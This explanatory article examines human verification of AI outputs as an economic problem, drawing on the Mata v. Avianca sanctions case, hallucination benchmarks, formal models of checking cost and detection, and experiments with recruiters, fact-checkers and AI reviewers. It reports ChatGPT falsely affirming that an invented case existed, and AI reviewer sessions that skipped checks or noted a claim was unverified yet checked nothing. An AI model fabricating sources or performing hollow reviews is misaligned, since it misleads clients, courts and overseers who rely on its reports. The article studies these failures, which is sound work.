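# Human checking of AI outputs as a safeguard: the cost of verification, reputation, liability and AI reliability

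## What does it mean for a human to check an AI's output, and why is it an economic problem?

Human checking of AI outputs means that a person verifies what an AI system produces before acting on it. In professional work, it is a common safeguard against hallucinations, which are plausible but baseless statements made by generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or code). Doctors, lawyers and engineers increasingly act on recommendations from these systems. The recommendations are usually right but occasionally baseless, and clients, courts and regulators expect the professional to catch the baseless ones. Checking takes time and effort, and a missed error would often hurt someone other than the person responsible for checking. Whether anyone checks, and how carefully, therefore depends on costs and incentives, and economists have begun to study it in those terms.

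The best-known failure of this safeguard occurred in a New York lawsuit. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had spent his career in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He asked ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine, for cases that supported his side. It gave him cases with judges' names and docket numbers. Judge Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that at least six of the cases did not exist.

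Two people could have caught the error before it reached the court. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and still put it before the judge. He reasoned that it might be unpublished or hard to access, and it did not occur to him that the program could have made it up. Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz could not practise in that court. He testified that he had read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and looked up none of the cases. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm after finding that they had stood by the fake opinions long after others had questioned them.

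### How often AI errs in professional work

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations. At the end of December 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill's count from the database. The number of new cases may have peaked, since Keckley (2026) reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that it fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

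Many of these filings come from people without a lawyer, who account for 60 percent of the American cases in an analysis that Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarised in October 2026. Many also come from professionals. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report of that search, describes a High Court dispute over $21 million in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented.

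The tally cannot be used to calculate an error rate. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out fakes that went undetected and all the filings in which a lawyer used AI and nothing went wrong.

Controlled tests come closer to measuring how often AI outputs are wrong. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and had a second AI add two follow-up questions to each conversation. They instructed the models under test to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated pipeline compared the claims with the cited sources. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best among the models, which date from late 2025, but 33 percent of its legal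 claims and 29 percent of its medical claims failed this check. In programming, 29 percent of its answers contained a package, function or installation command that does not exist. Without web search, the model's average failure rate across the four fields was 60 percent.

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, many of them about obscure material. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models hallucinated only around 1 percent of the time on an older test about well-documented topics. The gap between 1 and 30 percent matters more to professionals than either number, because the writing looks equally assured in both cases and they may not know which kind of question they have asked.

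Hallucination rates have fallen over time. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58 to 88 percent of questions about federal court cases, and notes that prominent law firms were still filing invented material in April 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before they answer, erred at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Newer systems are now in use, and they probably hallucinate less, since the more capable models within each family did so in the HalluHard test. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports scores of only 63.4 percent on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These scores are not hallucination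 rates, since a model can lose points for omissions as well as false claims, but they show that a checker still has many faults to find.

### The choice between a safe and a risky action

Many professional uses of AI share a simple structure. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes a decision-maker who must choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action harms nobody. The risky action brings him a gain, but in bad circumstances it also harms someone else by more than he gains. He does not know the circumstances in advance. An AI system gives him a recommendation, and he can follow it at once or check it first.

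A physician, for example, can prescribe an established medication or operate. If the AI recommends surgery based on a fabricated clinical study and the physician does not discover the fabrication, the patient may undergo an operation that harms him. A lawyer can settle a case or take it to trial. Invented precedents may make the trial look like the better choice, and the client then loses in court what a settlement would have secured. An engineer can build a bridge to a proven design or a new one. If the AI's case for the new design rests on made-up test results, the people who cross the bridge bear the danger.

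*AI reliability*, in this setting, is the probability that the output rests on sound information. The probability that the recommendation is right is higher, because an unsound recommendation can still be correct by luck. De Chiara and colleagues give the example of a correct diagnosis based on inexact information. A physician who follows it does no harm and may never learn that the information was inexact.

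### What a check consists of

Checking an AI's output means making a costly effort to find out whether it is sound. De Chiara and colleagues call this supervision, and other authors call it verification. Checking is different from redoing the task. Someone who looks up the six fake cases in *Mata* learns that they do not exist and should be thrown out, but not whether the claim was filed too late. To find that out, he would have to research the law himself, which is the work he hoped to avoid by using the AI. So when a check shows that an output is unsound, the decision-maker knows no more about the question than he did before consulting it.

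In practice, checking an AI's output can shade into redoing the work, and the *cost of checking* depends on how much must be redone. Confirming that a cited source exists may take a minute on a free website, but confirming that it supports the claim requires reading it. To test their automated pipeline, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and verify a little over 120 claims from ten AI answers about research papers. This took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim, because the students had to understand the papers before they could judge the AI's claims about them. At that rate, checking a brief with forty citations would take a lawyer an afternoon. The slower check also addresses the more common error. On the research questions, with web search switched on, 7 percent of Opus 4.5's claims failed because of the reference itself, while 29.5 percent attributed something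 to a source that did not support it.

The *detection rate* is the probability that a check exposes an unsound output, and it is below one for almost any check that people carry out. The two students had the papers in front of them and time to read, yet they disagreed in 7.5 percent of cases about whether the source supported the claim. A quick check can do much worse. Two of the cases that ChatGPT had supplied to Schwartz were on Fastcase, so a lawyer who sampled only those two would have been reassured about the rest. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, a check with a detection rate of about zero, and ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist".

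All of this concerns checking a single output, such as one diagnosis or one brief. Human oversight of AI also includes watching a system over time, which is a different job with different costs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they separate the two jobs by what the overseer looks at. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient's scan is overseeing in real time. A system designer who tracks the same tool's performance across many patients, and retrains it when its accuracy drifts, performs what they call systemic oversight. The designer may spot a pattern that no single scan reveals, but too late to help patients whose reports were already wrong.

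AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, fall between the two. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent produces intermediate actions faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and keeps interrupting the user for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and keep approving actions without paying close attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and they object that the burden falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools to carry it. Their argument is about agents, but LoDuca's signature on a brief he hadn't checked shows that the same problem can occur without one.

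### Hidden effort, and who bears the harm

LoDuca's reading of the brief shows why checking is hard to manage from outside. A signed document looks the same whether the signatory verified every citation or only skimmed the text. The court learned how he had read it only because a judge questioned him under oath, months later, after the other side had found the fake citations. Economists call this *hidden effort*, meaning that one person's care affects the welfare of another, who cannot observe it. A hospital can require its doctors to tick a box confirming that they reviewed the AI's report, but it cannot tell from the tick whether they paid attention. Even the outcome is a poor guide, since most outputs are sound and a careless checker will usually get away with it.

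When others can't see how much effort a decision-maker puts into checking, his care depends largely on what he himself stands to lose. He does all the work of a check, while much of the benefit goes to others. In *Mata*, Castel listed who is harmed when lawyers submit fake opinions: the opposing party spends time and money exposing them, the court loses time it owed to other cases, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. These harms fall on others, not on the lawyer who saves an hour by skipping the check. A professional who weighs only his own gains and losses will therefore tend to check less than the people exposed to his decisions would want.

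Reputation and liability make the professional bear part of the harm. A surgeon whose operation fails may lose patients, and an architect whose new design collapses may lose commissions. De Chiara and colleagues call this *reputational loss* and include in it the distress a conscientious professional feels at having hurt someone. The professional suffers this loss regardless of who compensates the victim. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay that compensation, which the law can assign to different parties, unlike reputational loss. Under operator liability, the professional who used the AI pays. Under developer liability, the company that made the AI pays if the professional followed its recommendation, and the professional then bears only the reputational loss.

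The developer can make its product more reliable by spending money on better data or more thorough testing before release. This effort is also hidden, because the professional sees the subscription price and the general state of the technology but not how much the developer spent on accuracy. How much the developer spends depends on whether it will have to pay when a user acts on a bad output, and on how many bad outputs users catch before any harm occurs. The professional decides whether a check is worth an hour of his time partly by guessing how much care the developer took.

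## When does it pay to check an AI recommendation, and what changes as the AI becomes more reliable?

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents on average exceeds the time and effort it takes. Checking a sound output prevents no loss, and the share of such checks grows as the AI improves, so at some level of reliability a sensible professional stops checking. The model by De Chiara and colleagues makes it possible to calculate that level and to see what happens to the people affected by the professional's decisions when the AI passes it.

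In the simplest case, the decision-maker bears the whole cost of a bad outcome. This is operator liability, or γ = 1 in the model, where γ is the share of the victim's compensation that the decision-maker must pay.

### The set-up

The decision-maker gains nothing from the safe action and V from the risky one. With probability q the circumstances are bad, and the risky action then also does harm H, which is larger than V, to a third party. He compensates the victim in full and suffers a reputational loss d, so his losses from a bad outcome total H + d.

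If he takes the risky action without any information, he earns V − q(H + d) on average. De Chiara and colleagues call an activity high-risk when this sum is negative, which happens when q is above V/(H + d). A surgeon who knew nothing about the patient in front of him would not operate. It helps to have a letter for the average loss from acting blind:

A = q(H + d) − V

This quantity recurs throughout because an unsound recommendation carries no information about the circumstances. Anyone who follows one lacks that information without knowing it.

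In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, chance first determines the circumstances, which nobody observes. The developer then privately invests in reliability and sets a price. The decision-maker forms an expectation of the AI's reliability, p, and decides whether to buy access. If he buys, he receives a recommendation, decides whether to check it, and acts. De Chiara and colleagues assume that his expectation of p is correct, so misplaced trust cannot arise in their model.

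With probability p the AI's output is sound, and the recommendation then matches the true circumstances. Otherwise it is a coin toss, favourable to the risky action half the time whatever the truth. An unfavourable recommendation settles the matter in a high-risk activity. The decision-maker takes the safe action, and he has no reason to check first, since even if he found the advice to be baseless he would be back to acting blind, and the safe action would still be best. He only ever checks good news. (In a low-risk activity he would take the risky action anyway, so there it is the unfavourable recommendation that may deserve a check.)

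After a favourable recommendation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the circumstances are good:

(1 + p)(1 − q) / [(1 + p)(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose q is 0.3 and p is 0.5. Before he consults the AI, the decision-maker believes there is a 70 percent chance that the circumstances are good. A favourable recommendation raises this to 87.5 percent.

A check costs k and, if the output is unsound, exposes the fault with probability m. De Chiara and colleagues give examples of such faults: case law irrelevant to the dispute, a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms, or a bridge too low for the shipping channel beneath it. If the check exposes a fault, the decision-maker discards the recommendation and his belief drops back to 70 percent. If it finds nothing, and m is 0.8, his belief rises to about 96 percent. It doesn't reach 100 percent because the check misses one in five unsound outputs.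 In the model, a check never flags a sound output as unsound.

### Where checking starts and stops

Each time the decision-maker consults the AI, there are two ways in which he can receive a favourable recommendation. With probability p(1 − q) it is sound, and acting on it gains him V. With probability (1 − p)/2 it is unsound, and acting on it loses him A on average. If he follows every favourable recommendation without a check, he can therefore expect

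p(1 − q)V − (1 − p)A/2

This is positive, so that unchecked use of the AI pays, when p is above

A / [A + 2(1 − q)V]

Checking changes the sum in two ways. He avoids a share m of the losses from unsound recommendations, and he pays k for every favourable one, sound or not. He can now expect

p(1 − q)(V − k) − (1 − p)[(1 − m)A + k]/2

which is positive when p is above

[(1 − m)A + k] / [(1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)]

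This is the lower end of the *checking range*, the levels of reliability at which he uses the AI and checks it. An AI less reliable than this isn't worth consulting, even if he checks it.

To find the upper end, write u for the probability that a favourable recommendation is unsound. A check saves him A when the recommendation is unsound and he notices, which happens with probability m·u. So the check pays as long as m·u·A is at least k. As the AI becomes more reliable, u shrinks, and the saving no longer covers the cost once p exceeds

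[mA − k] / [mA − k + 2(1 − q)k]

Above this level he follows favourable recommendations without looking into them.

The checking range can also be empty. A check is worth most to someone who would otherwise be undecided between acting on the recommendation and ignoring it. That is the case at the level of p where unchecked use just breaks even, and there u equals V/[q(H + d)]. If the check doesn't pay at that point, it doesn't pay anywhere. Putting this value of u into the rule m·u·A ≥ k gives the condition for checking to occur at all:

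m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V·A)

The left-hand side measures how much detection a unit of effort buys. De Chiara and colleagues call supervision efficient when the condition holds.

### A worked example

De Chiara and colleagues draw one of their graphs with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. The thresholds and probabilities below come from putting these values into the formulas above, and the paper does not report these results.

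The decision-maker loses 24 from a bad outcome, six times what he stands to gain, so the activity is high-risk whenever q is above one sixth. If he acts without checking, he loses A = 3.2 on average. The ratio m/k is 4, far above the 0.56 that the condition requires, so checking is worthwhile over a wide range.

| AI reliability (p) | How often the AI is right | What the decision-maker does | Chance of harm per consultation |
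|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.136 | Below 57% | Takes the safe action | 0 |
| 0.136 to 0.894 | 57% to 95% | Checks favourable recommendations, and acts if he finds no fault | Falls from 2.6% to 0.3% |
| Above 0.894 | Above 95% | Acts on favourable recommendations unchecked | Falls from 1.6% to 0 |

If he could not check, he would ignore the AI until its reliability reached 0.364. At that level, checking raises the AI's value to him from zero to 0.7 per consultation, which makes a mediocre AI worth using.

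At the other end, he stops checking when the chance that a favourable recommendation is unsound falls to k/(mA), here about 8 percent. The threshold is this high partly because an unsound recommendation is often right by luck and a check would catch only four in five of the unsound ones.

The cost of a check has a large effect on where he stops. With everything else in the example unchanged:

| Cost of a check (k) | Checking starts at p = | Checking stops at p = | Chance of harm just before he stops | Just after |
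|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.111 | 0.973 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.894 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.171 | 0.794 | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.281 | 0.527 | 1.4% | 7.1% |

When a check costs a quarter of what the risky action brings in, the human checker stops checking while nearly half of the AI's outputs are still unsound. If a check costs more than about 1.42, he never checks.

The detection rate matters as much, and 0.8 may be too high. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) fitted a related model to the records of one clinician who read 38 cases with and without an AI's help. The fit implies that the clinician detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. This is a rough estimate from one person, and the standard was strict, since a case counted as correct only if all fourteen findings were right. But with m at 0.09 in the example above, the condition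 fails and checking is never worthwhile.

### The jump in harm when checking stops

Within the range where checking pays, a more reliable AI is safer. Just below the top of that range, at a reliability of 0.894, about 0.3 percent of consultations lead to harm. Just above it, the doctor or lawyer stops checking, and the figure rises to 1.6 percent even though the AI is no worse. The increase is fivefold because checking caught four in five unsound outputs. The risk returns to its earlier level only when unsound outputs become five times rarer, at a reliability of about 0.979. Between 0.894 and 0.979, patients or clients face a greater risk than they did with a slightly less reliable AI whose outputs were still checked.

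If the decision-maker bears every cost, this jump causes no loss to society. When he stops checking, the chance of harm rises by 1.27 percentage points, and at 24 per case the extra harm costs 0.305 per consultation. He saves 0.136 in checks. He also gains 0.170 from the risky actions he used to forgo when a check exposed the recommendation as baseless, because each of them brings him V whether or not it does harm. Apart from rounding, the two gains equal the extra cost, because at this point he is indifferent between checking and not checking. Since he pays for all the harm, his gains and losses are also society's. De Chiara and colleagues conclude more generally that operator liability gives him socially efficient incentives both to check and to choose his action. Their conclusion assumes that compensation makes the victim whole, which is more plausible when the harm is a lost lawsuit than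 when it is a death.

The jump becomes a loss when some of the harm falls on others. Suppose the decision-maker bears only three quarters of H, perhaps because some victims do not sue. He now stops checking at a reliability of 0.806. At that point the chance of harm rises from 0.6 to 2.9 percent, and he is no worse off, but victims bear an extra 0.117 per consultation in uncompensated harm. That is a net loss of nearly 6 percent of what the AI was worth to everyone together, and some loss persists until reliability reaches 0.894, the level at which he should have stopped checking. If he bears only half of H, he never checks, and he acts on favourable recommendations from almost any AI. Developer liability has a similar effect on him, because it leaves only his reputation at stake.

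Huang and colleagues find a similar problem between an employee and an employer. In their numerical illustration, the worker gains 8 if a task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The calculation here applies these values to a worker who cannot spot the AI's errors and for whom doing the task takes effort worth 1. Handing the task to the AI would save that effort but lower his expected payoff from the outcome by 1.4, so he does the task himself. If a better AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, he would lose only 0.7 by handing the task over, so he does. The employer then loses 1.3 in expected payoff and recovers only 0.3 from the saved effort, because it counts only part of the worker's effort as its own cost. The better AI therefore leaves the employer worse off, even though the worker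 is neither biased nor mistaken.

Both models consider one task at a time, but a better AI may also increase the number of tasks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have severe consequences, gives the example of a review agency. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

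### When the checker can choose how long to look

De Chiara and colleagues treat a check as something the decision-maker either does or skips, but many real checks can be more or less thorough. A lawyer with forty citations can look up three of them or all forty, and can spend a minute or an hour on each. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that can last any length of time. Lijo is an independent researcher whose main interest is how much time AI really saves.

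In his model a worker receives an AI draft that contains an error with some probability, the draft's error rate. If there is an error, every further minute of looking is equally likely to reveal it, given that it has not come to light so far. The chance of having found it after t minutes is then

1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s, which dealt with looking for a target whose position the searcher does not know. An error that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs C minutes to put right later. The worker counts C as if it were his own cost, even when it falls on someone else, so this too is a model of full responsibility.

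How long should he look? One more minute finds the error with probability 1/κ if it is there and still hidden, and finding it saves C − R minutes. The minute is worth spending as long as the saving, times the probability of success, exceeds one minute. He should therefore stop when the probability that the draft still contains a hidden error has fallen to

κ / (C − R)

The draft's original error rate does not appear in this expression. A worker with a bad draft has to look for longer to bring the probability down to that level, and a worker with a good draft gets there quickly, but they stop at the same level of remaining risk. Two results follow. The rate of escaped errors stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI's own error rate falls below κ/(C − R), at which point checking no longer pays. And the optimal checking time is

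κ × ln(error rate ÷ [κ/(C − R)])

so it falls with the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold improvement in the AI removes the same number of minutes, about 2.3κ, as long as checking still pays. An improvement from 90 to 99 percent accuracy and one from 99 to 99.9 percent look very different on a leaderboard, but when errors are costly enough they save a careful worker the same amount of time.

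In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and C is 600 minutes, so the stopping level is 0.85 percent. The table below applies his formulas to these values. The two columns on the right describe a worker who believes the AI errs one-tenth as often as it does.

| Draft error rate | Optimal checking time | Errors that escape | Checking time with tenfold over-trust | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
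| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 0 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 30 percent to 1 percent, the careful worker saves seventeen minutes per draft, but the quality of what he hands over doesn't improve. Quality would improve over that range only if checking became easier, for example if the AI linked each claim to the page that supports it. Easier checking reduces κ, which lowers the level of risk at which it makes sense to stop checking.

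Reviewing every output in full also limits how much time an AI can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Even an AI that worked instantly and never erred could make the task at most 3.7 times faster, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

### What over-trust changes

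The careful worker in these models knows how reliable the AI is, but real users have to guess. The right-hand columns of the table show that users who overestimate its reliability finish sooner but let more errors through. When the error rate is above 8.5 percent, a worker who over-trusts the AI tenfold spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the later harm from the additional errors is included. An employer who measures only time spent will think this worker is more productive than the careful one.

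Trusting the AI too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. By Lijo's formula, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times more often than it does wastes about 7 minutes per draft in this example, roughly a fifth of the loss from the opposite mistake. Extra checking takes only minutes and still catches some errors, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Huang and colleagues find a matching result in their model. Workers who overestimate the AI hand over more tasks, which widens the range in which the quality of their work declines. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, so they miss some of its benefits but also avoid some of its harms.

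A worker can find out whether he is over-trusting the AI only by checking its outputs. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, he would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A good score on a public benchmark can't replace that audit, because he needs to know the error rate on his own kind of task.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The rate of escaped errors stays flat only if every minute of checking is equally productive. Lijo also tried detection curves on which the chance of success per minute falls or rises during the search. With those curves, the logarithmic law fails and the escape rate changes as the AI becomes more reliable. If the checker finds the obvious errors first and later minutes yield less, the stopping rule ends the check of a bad draft at a higher level of remaining risk, so the escape rate falls somewhat as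 the AI improves. If the checker must understand the draft before he can find anything, later minutes yield more and the escape rate rises as the AI improves.

The sudden jump in harm also returns in that second case. Under Lijo's equal-minutes assumption, checking time shrinks gradually to zero as the AI improves, and harm never jumps. But a checker who needs to warm up gains almost nothing from the first minute, so he either checks properly or not at all. With the rising curve that Lijo tried and the same costs as before, the formulas imply that checking time drops from 5.6 minutes to zero when the AI's error rate falls below 1.3 percent. Escaped errors then rise from about 0.4 to 1.3 percent. The postgraduates who verified claims for Fan and colleagues needed this kind of warm-up, since they had to understand each paper first.

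Huang and colleagues argue that abrupt switches are a general feature of delegating work to AI, whatever the particular curves. Their argument is strongest for the step from doing a task oneself to handing it over. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks he delegates, so he delegates all of them or none, and a tiny change in the AI's ability can tip him from one to the other. The switch becomes smooth when they add a cost that grows with the extent of delegation. The move from checked to unchecked delegation, however, is gradual in their model. It happens where even the first bit of checking stops being worthwhile, so checking effort shrinks to zero as it nears that point, as it does in Lijo's model.

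Lijo also assumes that the worker commits to a checking time in advance and keeps reading even after he finds an error. If he stops at the first error instead, the escape rate is only approximately flat. It is 0.60 percent when the AI errs on 30 percent of drafts and 0.84 percent when it errs on 2 percent, so it is slightly higher with the better AI.

*Flow-by-Flow* disputes the assumption in all these calculations that the checker's ability to spot errors stays constant. As an AI becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. The cost of finding an error in a very accurate output can then rise. In the terms of De Chiara and colleagues, m would fall as p rises, and checking would stop sooner than the formula suggests. If m had dropped to 0.5 by the time the AI was fairly reliable, the decision-maker in the worked example would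 stop checking at 0.833 instead of 0.894, and he would have let through more harm before he stopped.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of his predictions, that checking rises with the logarithm of the error rate and that over-trust makes work faster and worse. In place of human reviewers, he used separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, each checking a short AI-drafted brief on the finances of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error.

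In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer looked up more lines on average as that rate rose, but 96 percent of the reviews made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5 percent, 54 percent checked every line, and from 10 percent upwards all of them did. The average number of lookups rises with the logarithm of the error rate, but this mostly reflects a switch from checking nothing to checking everything near the break-even point. The behaviour is closer to the all-or-nothing check of De Chiara and colleagues than to Lijo's own model. Partial checks would still have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate part of the experiment.

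The experiment offers almost no evidence on whether escaped errors stay constant as the AI becomes more reliable. A full check of nine lookups caught every planted error, whereas Lijo's formula describes a search that could always continue. At the low error rates, reviewers often skipped the check, but there was at most one faulty draft for them to miss.

The result on over-trust is clearer. Lijo took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 percent and told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when it was told the true rate for the same drafts, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs instead of none. Based on the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer still corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure,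 and all the errors that escaped came from reviews that never looked at such a line.

It is uncertain how far this applies to people. Human professionals are not given a list of what each error costs, and an AI that does the calculations in its instructions may only be following those instructions. Lijo tested a single reviewer model on one kind of task, in a study large enough to detect only big effects, and prepared the paper with substantial help from another Claude model. He fixed his hypotheses and analysis before the main run but did not register them externally. For organisations that already use one AI to check another, the most practical finding may be that a warning often failed to prompt any checking. In a further 40 reviews, Lijo gave the reviewer the same false figure of 3 percent and told it to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer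 noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing.

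## Do people check in practice, and can they be paid to?

The calculations so far describe a decision-maker who knows how often the AI errs, checks when it is worthwhile, and makes good use of what he finds. Real people can go wrong at each step. Someone who misses an AI's error may not have looked for it, may have trusted the AI more than its record justified, or may have seen the evidence but weighed it badly, for example by preferring his own hunch to sound advice. An employer needs to know which of these is happening, because a bonus for care may make people check more carefully but won't make their hunches more accurate.

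### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

An early experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), seemed to show that people do worse with a better AI because they stop paying attention. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at about $40 an hour on average, and gave each one 44 job applications. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every applicant's measured ability in mathematics. The recruiters had to decide whether that ability was above a threshold, and they earned a bonus of up to $20 that rose with their accuracy.

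Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised on twelve applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, made less effort, and were more likely to simply accept the recommendation. Their judgements were also less accurate, mainly among the more experienced recruiters.

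He explains this with a model in which a recruiter always finds the right answer if he makes an effort, and follows the AI if he doesn't. The recruiter makes no mistakes when the AI is useless, because he does all the work himself, or when it is perfect, because he does no work and follows it. In between, he sometimes relies on the AI when it is wrong, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves. The jump in harm in the model by De Chiara and colleagues has the same cause.

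The accuracy figures do not fit this explanation well. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. Accepting everything the better AI recommended would have given a score of about 85 percent. Recruiters using the better AI must therefore have overruled it on more than one applicant in ten, and been wrong more often than right when they did so. Dell'Acqua's model cannot produce that result, because in the model effort never leads to a mistake. He acknowledges that this rules out people who rate their own judgement above that of a more accurate machine.

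Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would appear again if the experiment were repeated. On a measure that takes the recruiters' stated confidence into account, the difference was only just statistically significant, and only with additional controls. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well", with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well", with "some" mistakes, so the recruiters may have reacted to this wording. Collins is more confident about the results on time and effort. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people look less carefully when they believe the AI is good, but weak evidence that an employer should buy a worse AI.

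### Effort, trust and overconfidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky separately measured people's effort, trust in the AI and trust in themselves. They asked members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Participants saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave to each statement being true, and they could search the web. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent chance of being true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning another $20. In September 2024, a second group judged 40 statements each, some with the AI's help and some without.

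People made less effort when the AI's rating was more confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated fifty-fifty. This is sensible, and it agrees in direction with Lijo's logarithmic law of checking time. In the second stage, showing people the AI's assessment reduced the share of statements for which they consulted an outside source from 69 to 63 percent, and the average time from 48 to 45 seconds. The effect on what they knew was small. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own information, taken alone, would have given the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often overall, and 2.7 points less often for statements that the AI rated false with high confidence.

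Misjudging how much to trust the AI also lowered people's accuracy very little. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's assessment roughly the weight it deserved but gave far too much weight to their own findings. Of the statements people called definitely true, 16 percent were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people form beliefs, and Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis.

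Unlike the fact-checkers, professional radiologists were not overconfident in their own judgment, but they undervalued the AI's advice, according to a 2023 study by Agarwal and others that compared their assessments of the same cases with and without AI help. Agarwal and colleagues compare radiologists and fact-checkers with a formula that gives one weight to the AI's advice and another to the person's own judgment. A weight of 1 means that a person changes his mind exactly as far as the evidence justifies, provided the two sources are independent. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6.

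Suppose that a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist's own reading puts the chance at 30 percent, and the AI's puts it at 90 percent. Correctly combined, the two readings give 79 percent. With the radiologists' weights the result is 46 percent, so the radiologist would probably dismiss a finding he should have accepted. With the fact-checkers' weights it is 60 percent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

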